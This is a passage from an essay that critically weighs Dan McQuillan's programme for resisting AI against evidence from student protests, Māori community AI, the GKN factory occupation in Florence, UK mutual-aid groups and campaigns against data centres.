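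Ten days after the walkout, Hernandez and her friend Akila Robinson wrote to Zuckerberg. By then the school had dropped Summit for the two oldest year groups, and the pair asked him to cancel it for the younger two. They also wanted him to meet students and parents, redesign the program before any other school adopted it, and pay attention to consent. Summit was collecting disability and suspension records, among much else, and they said it disclosed personal information to 19 other corporations.

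The students won about half of what they wanted. Summit's own chief program officer had recommended that concession, blaming the school's "hasty" introduction of the program. The city's education department followed the advice and kept Summit for the younger students, with more training for their teachers.

The case still supports McQuillan on one important point, because the school changed course within days of a collective protest after individual complaints had failed. He also accurately quotes the students' letter on the loss of "human interaction, teacher support, and discussion". But the students asked for a redesign and an independent evaluation, the kinds of remedy he usually dismisses, and they addressed their demands to a chief executive. Neither reporter describes Summit as AI. The program also often did not work, and it is easier to organise a walkout against a program that doesn't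 work.

### From better machines to none

McQuillan once hoped for a redesign too. In *Data Luddism*, apparently from the mid-2010s, he thought people had a chance to adapt the new machines to support the commons. He mentioned liquid democracy software, which lets people vote on an issue themselves or lend their vote to someone they trust. He also had hopes for the blockchain, a shared record kept without a central authority, which has since become better known for financial speculation. He thought it might help groups manage common resources and deal with members who take without contributing.

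McQuillan, in *Deep Bureaucracy and Autonomist AI*, an essay from around 2021, called for an "alter-AI". Councils of citizens and of AI workers would remake the technology, starting from struggles over housing, disability and welfare, and look for algorithms that could help rebuild the commons. A year later he was still asking for a technical practice that serves the common good, in a passage that appears in *How can AI become a "machinery of the commons"?*

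McQuillan's idea of an alter-AI contained a contradiction from the start. In the same essay, he explained that machine learning works by optimisation, then wrote that reforming this kind of optimisation was not enough and that it had to be destroyed. It is hard to see what would be left to remake. He later removed the contradiction by refusing AI, but that meant giving up the hope of remaking it.

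Events have also led McQuillan to focus his constructive work on energy, care and assemblies, and much less on algorithms. The scoring systems he had studied were often simple, and a determined group could imagine rewriting one. Large generative models cost too much for that. In *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover*, he says that the arrival of generative AI, together with the rise of the far right, sped up the developments his book had tried to prevent.

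### Could a community own its AI?

Others on the left have kept the earlier hope. In a London talk, *Artificial Intelligence: To Participate or to Abolish?*, Galanos (2025) described critics as swinging between two positions: that technology will change if enough people have a say in it, and that capitalism is built into these systems and honest critics should refuse them.

In *Governable Stacks against Digital Colonialism*, Schneider argues for building technology that people can govern themselves. Schneider draws on anticolonial movements, whose leaders insisted on self-government in daily life both as a goal and as the way to reach it. The big online platforms are poor places to practise self-government, so people need governable stacks, a stack being the set of technologies that a service depends on, from the hardware up to the app. McQuillan should find this hard to dismiss, because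 he makes the same prefigurative argument for people's councils.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has done this with AI. Mahelona (2022) explained in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* that big technology companies did not yet see an economic opportunity in the Māori language, so Te Hiku built its own models. The models turn speech into text, produce synthetic speech, and give learners immediate feedback on their pronunciation. Te Hiku protects its work with a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. It had $15 million in funding, more than most communities could raise.

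The companies later took an interest, which made ownership more urgent. Te Taka Keegan, a professor at the University of Waikato who worked on a separate Māori speech model, complains in *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech’s Values* (2026) that overseas companies "scraped all of that data with no input from us". If Māori speakers refused to build anything, those companies would still have their systems, and no Māori-built system would compete with them.

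In *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum*, McQuillan (2026) argues that the liberal push for digital sovereignty helps "emerging technofascism". He is thinking of governments that want national AI, and his argument does not carry over easily to a people whose language a colonial state suppressed. In his summary of another talk, he says that decomputing draws on decolonialism as well as degrowth.

Much of his case rests on scale, but very small language models do not need a hyperscale data centre to run. In *The Big Ones Scare Me*, mtslive discusses two projects by the company Pleias that use such models on cheap computers with no internet connection. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Small AI models gain traction around the world* (2026), small AI is often the only kind available to people in poor countries, where the World Bank found that just 0.7 percent of internet users had tried ChatGPT.

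McQuillan could fairly reply that developers often train small models on the output of large ones, so a village could own its model outright and still depend on the data centre it had campaigned against. A people's council could check for this before deciding, and might well turn down the rented tutor but keep the Māori pronunciation coach. That choice would fit his definition of decomputing, but not his statement that he would write off AI as we know it.

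## Could it work?

Whichever tools people keep, they still have to run the services and workshops McQuillan wants in place of the ones they reject. The factory at Campi Bisenzio, outside Florence, is the closest he comes to a working model.

### The factory near Florence

On 9 July 2021 the owners of GKN Driveline's car axle plant dismissed more than 400 workers by email. Workers occupied the plant within hours and held it for over five years, the longest workplace occupation in Italy's history according to *The factory occupation constructing new futures* (Feltrin, 2026). They held it through a permanent assembly, working in shifts to keep it going. Unbias the News explains that this tactic relies on a right in the Italian constitution.

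The workers had only planned to switch to making cargo bikes and solar panels, though McQuillan writes as if they had already done so. The plant has stood closed since the dismissals. Their co-operative needed about €11.5 million, according to labournet.tv's *Update occupied GKN factory*, and by October 2024 supporters had subscribed for €1.3 million in shares. At that stage subscribers only had to promise to pay later (Feltrin, *Ex GKN Florence*, 2026). In July 2026 L'Indipendente's *Ex GKN* (2026) put the money raised at €1.15 million, from about 2,000 backers. LegnanoNews (2026) reported more than €1.5 million that month, perhaps because it included pledges.

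The workers also went to the authorities, first to demand nationalisation. When Giorgia Meloni's government made that hopeless, they drafted a regional law under which a public consortium could take over the site. Tuscany passed it in December 2024, and the consortium was set up the next July. It then sat idle for months because nobody had appointed the auditor it legally needed. Feltrin, who sympathises with the workers, thinks the region's centre-left leaders did not want the example to spread.

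Feltrin also says the consortium never began functioning, which is too strong. Met's *Ex GKN, adottato il Piano Regolatore Consortile* reports that it has adopted a land-use plan for the site. Nove da Firenze's *Contro la crisi industriale 400 milioni e i dubbi sull'ex GKN* reported in October 2026 that the plan sets aside at least 5,000 square metres for established firms, start-ups and workers' co-operatives. In the same article, a right-wing opponent of the consortium complained that its calls for interested businesses had drawn no replies. McQuillan's distrust of officials looks fairly sound here, since the workers did not get the factory even after they got their law.

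In July 2026 the co-operative stopped waiting and announced that it would start production in a rented building in September. It planned to employ 24 people in the first year and 47 by the fifth, making cargo bikes and installing and recycling solar panels. In the original plan, solar panels were the main product and bikes were a sideline. The co-operative needs €3.7 million for the new plan, about half of it in loans, and expects to make a profit from 2028. It is unclear whether production has begun.

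The occupation itself is over. Braun's *Besetzte GKN-Fabrik bei Florenz* (2026) reported in August that the occupiers had decided to leave in return for unpaid wages. By mid-October they had gone and the gate was chained and padlocked, according to a report from the newspaper La Nazione carried by Zazoom (*Gkn finita l'occupazione Una catena al cancello Blindato il concordato*, 2026). Lawyers for about sixty former workers have since agreed on two months' back pay, which the workers will receive only if a court approves the owner's settlement with its creditors (Zazoom, *Ex Gkn svolta giudiziaria Agli operai due mesi di arretrati*, 2026). The court had set a hearing for 25 November.

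If everything goes to plan, the co-operative will replace about one in nine of the lost jobs. That is a disappointing result for five years of effort, though most workers who lose a factory get no new jobs out of the dispute. The campaign also produced a workers' mutual-aid society that runs a shop, a brewery and a pizzeria. Pellizzoni and Bastos Sergio Do Nascimento (2026), in *Relazioni industriali o transizione giusta?*, point to a legal order that treats a firm as private property for private benefit. Solidarity raised start-up money and kept the dispute going, but the workers still did not own the building.

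### What became of Britain's mutual-aid groups

The groups that formed in Britain during the COVID-19 pandemic were a far larger experiment, and closer to what McQuillan means by mutual aid. People mainly shopped for neighbours who had to stay indoors. By July 2020 there were over 4,000 groups with as many as three million participants, according to estimates in the Academy of Social Sciences' *Understanding and supporting the role of mutual aid groups*. Drury and Ntontis (2022), in *Case study*, mention only tens of thousands of people. The gap may depend on whether the count includes everyone who joined an online group or only those who did the shopping.

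At first the mutual-aid groups did better than the official alternative. The National Health Service signed up 750,000 volunteers for its own scheme, but gave them fewer than 20,000 tasks in the first week. *What have we learned about COVID-19 volunteering in the UK?*, a 2021 review of the research, credits the groups with saving lives while public services struggled to respond. This is good evidence for the argument McQuillan takes from cybernetics, that people on the spot can deal with more kinds of problems than a central office.

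The same review found that many mutual aid groups became much less active once lockdown eased, and that groups which tried to expand beyond a few streets often lacked organisation and co-ordination. Research from 2022 cited by the Big Issue found that about 40 percent were still going, or roughly 1,600 groups if the original estimate is right. Nobody seems to have made a similar count for the fifth anniversary.

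Some of the decline isn't a failure, because a group that exists to do shopping in a lockdown can reasonably stop when the lockdown ends. But McQuillan wants mutual aid to be a lasting part of society, so the groups that survived matter most to him. In *‘All together now’*, Cocking, Vestergren and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 people who had taken part in mutual aid in south-east England. The interviewees often described a new sense of shared identity, and liked that the help was local and went both ways. Many said they would continue if the need remained, but 17 interviews are too few to establish how many people did.

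Researchers at Glasgow Caledonian University studied mutual aid groups in four parts of Scotland. They found that many were still operating at the end of 2020, but very few resembled their original form, and the successful ones had found ways to work with established organisations. Elsewhere, some groups became charities so that they could apply for grants, and others turned into food banks.

Oxford Mutual Aid, one of the survivors, supports more than 1,000 people a month with food parcels. It told the Big Issue that demand had reached a two-year peak, largely because of benefit cuts, and it feared running out of capacity. A group in that position is making up for what the state has withdrawn, and much of the help is probably not reciprocated.

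Drury and Ntontis add that places with more social capital, meaning stronger ties and trust between residents, tended to have more groups. This is a problem for McQuillan's programme, which starts from the people whom the existing system treats worst. On a street where people have just moved in or work nights, residents may need mutual aid more than people on nearby streets do and be less able to organise it.

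### Who stops a data centre?

McQuillan's most specific advice concerns data centres, and campaigners against them have had the most striking results. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion (The Online Citizen, *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in those three months.

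These totals combine blocked projects with delayed ones. Data Center Watch separated the two in an earlier count, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. Campaigners had blocked only $18 billion of projects over two years and delayed the other $46 billion. Even so, the movement has grown fast and is now a serious obstacle to the industry.

Data Center Watch does not break down its totals by method, so its figures cannot show whether McQuillan is right to call appeals to the authorities fruitless and to rely on open assemblies instead. It attributes the surge partly to communities learning how to run such a campaign, which fits his argument. But it also credits state lawmakers with making the rules less predictable for developers, which fits poorly with his dismissal of appeals to the authorities.

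Individual cases count against his argument more clearly. In August 2025 residents packed public meetings in Tucson, Arizona, over a large data centre called Project Blue, and the city council then voted unanimously against bringing the site into the city. The same month a judge in Virginia voided the rezoning for the huge Prince William Digital Gateway. Residents had sued to make the county follow the rules, and the judge found that it had not given proper public notice before its hearing.

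Elections have had a less direct effect. In November 2025, voters in Georgia removed two members of the commission that regulates electricity companies, after a campaign about rising bills. This put pressure on the utilities that supply data centres, but did not itself stop a data centre.

McQuillan could reply, probably correctly, that the Tucson council would never have voted that way without hundreds of angry residents in the room. In that case, assemblies and official procedures work together, with residents applying pressure and a body with legal power making the decision. Campaigners who took him at his word and skipped the planning hearing would have given up their best chance.

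He has a better point about what such victories don't change. After the vote in Tucson, the developer pursued the same site under the county's rules. According to Data Center Watch's earlier report, opponents mostly worry about utility bills, water, noise, property values and green space. A developer that pays for its own power lines and uses less water may win many of them over. People who want less computing in total, as McQuillan does, need a way to keep a project that one town has refused from moving to the next. A federation of local councils might manage it if nearly every town joined. A national limit would be more reliable, but only a state can enforce one.

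### What the reviewers made of the alternative

Reviewers disagreed about the book's proposals, which they discussed less than its criticism of AI. Cabello Fernández-Delgado (2024), in *Dan McQuillan, Resisting AI*, thought the last three chapters the best part and called the proposals "carefully elaborated". Andrus and tang, who share McQuillan's preference for collective action over technical fixes, found the proposals vaguer than they had hoped. They wanted him to explore what an anti-fascist AI system might look like, an idea he has since given up on, and what part the people who build AI should play in changing society.

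Cabello Fernández-Delgado's one substantial objection is that McQuillan is wrong to dismiss the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, as a remedy. His example is noyb, an organisation that brings privacy cases against technology companies. He argues that Meta had held back its social network Threads from the EU largely out of fear of such litigation. He thinks lawsuits of this kind fit McQuillan's own ethics of care and could serve as a collective tactic. The example has weakened since he wrote, because Meta launched Threads in the EU in December 2023, five months after its American release.

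Schneider, whose work on governable technology is close to McQuillan's in spirit, gives the harshest judgement. In a review for *Information & Culture*, he calls the recent record of assemblies like those McQuillan proposes "tragically meager". He says that co-operative platforms have struggled against rivals with venture capital, and that big technology companies have absorbed much of the work volunteers did in common. No notable popular assemblies formed against ChatGPT. He thinks the closest thing to a major victory over corporate AI was the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, run by an old-fashioned trade union.

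I think Schneider is right about the writers, and the data-centre campaigns only partly answer him. McQuillan can now point to hundreds of local groups that did not exist when Schneider wrote, but groups that have lawyers and take part in planning hearings are not the anti-institutional assemblies Schneider was discussing. Schneider also complains that McQuillan overlooks the play and ingenuity that many people find in chatbots, and suspects that they will not recognise their experience in the book. He still does not want McQuillan to drop the idea of abolition, because he thinks theory should keep such ideas thinkable.

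### Taking over one service at a time

Some objections apply to any politics that relies on small self-governing groups. Volunteers get tired, but a hospital needs the same staff on an ordinary day in the tenth year as in the first week of an emergency. Towns on the same river have to agree on how much water each may take, and an assembly upstream has little reason to take less. Poor districts also need money from rich ones, and somebody has to collect it even if the rich districts feel no solidarity.

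McQuillan proposes to co-ordinate the councils by federating them. Federation may settle a dispute between councils that want to agree, but it is less help when one refuses, and he does not say who could make that council comply.

McQuillan responds to the larger problem of state power in *Beyond AI*, where he argues that people can reclaim critical infrastructures without first capturing the government or waiting for the wider order to collapse. He addresses this argument to people whose everyday services are already breaking down.

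If the people of a town took over its failing waterworks, they could probably run it, and might repair leaks that a distant owner had ignored. But they would still buy chlorine, pump parts and electricity from outside, and depend on a laboratory to test the water. The claim is reasonable as long as the wider economy keeps working. Paris, for example, took its water supply back into public hands in 2010, though the city government, rather than residents, did this by letting private contracts expire.

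If the rest of the system is collapsing, the claim is much harder to believe. Britain's mutual-aid groups are again the best evidence, because they formed when ordinary life had broken down. Yet the volunteers collected food from supermarkets that lorries were still supplying, and the government was paying the wages of millions of people whose workplaces had closed. In Italy, too, the GKN workers lived partly on unemployment benefit, and L'Indipendente blames official delays for running it down. In both countries, people organised the last step themselves but relied on large institutions for the earlier ones. McQuillan quotes an old slogan of the Industrial Workers of the World, an American union, about building the new world in the shell of the old, but these examples suggest that the builders would need the old institutions to keep working for a while.

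### What if AI works?

McQuillan's recent case depends heavily on the belief that AI does not work. In 2025 he wrote of "fake automation", and *Beyond AI* describes a technology that cannot deliver what was promised.

The code that AI systems now write shows that this verdict is too sweeping. AI may still do badly at other kinds of work, but a programme meant to last decades should not depend on that.

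If AI keeps improving, people will give up more by refusing it, and McQuillan will no longer be able to argue that public services that adopt it get only a shoddy imitation of the work it replaces. Some services still will, but he would have to show this case by case.

McQuillan's objections to sorting people still hold, as one of his own examples shows. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team in the Trump administration, used a language model to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The team instructed it to mark contracts for diversity programmes as "munchable", meaning fit for cancellation. McQuillan objects that the model understood nothing about medical care. But a better model would have found the diversity contracts more reliably, and the people who depended on them would still have lost them. The exercise was dangerous because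 a few people could write an instruction that nobody affected could refuse.

The problem of concentrated ownership gets worse if AI works, because more people and public bodies will depend on the few companies that can afford to build the largest models. Whether energy use becomes a bigger problem is less clear. Useful AI will attract more customers and use more electricity, but people may decide that some of its uses are worth the power. McQuillan would then have to argue about which uses deserve it, as his people's councils are supposed to do, and could no longer treat all of AI's energy use as waste.

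Capable AI would weaken McQuillan's methods more than his arguments. The Hollywood writers could win a strike because the studios still needed people to write scripts. Home carers who jointly refuse scheduling software have power over their manager for the same reason. An employer that can do without its staff can wait for them to give up, however united they are. Residents near a proposed data centre would keep more of their leverage, since even a company with no employees needs land, water and a connection to the grid.
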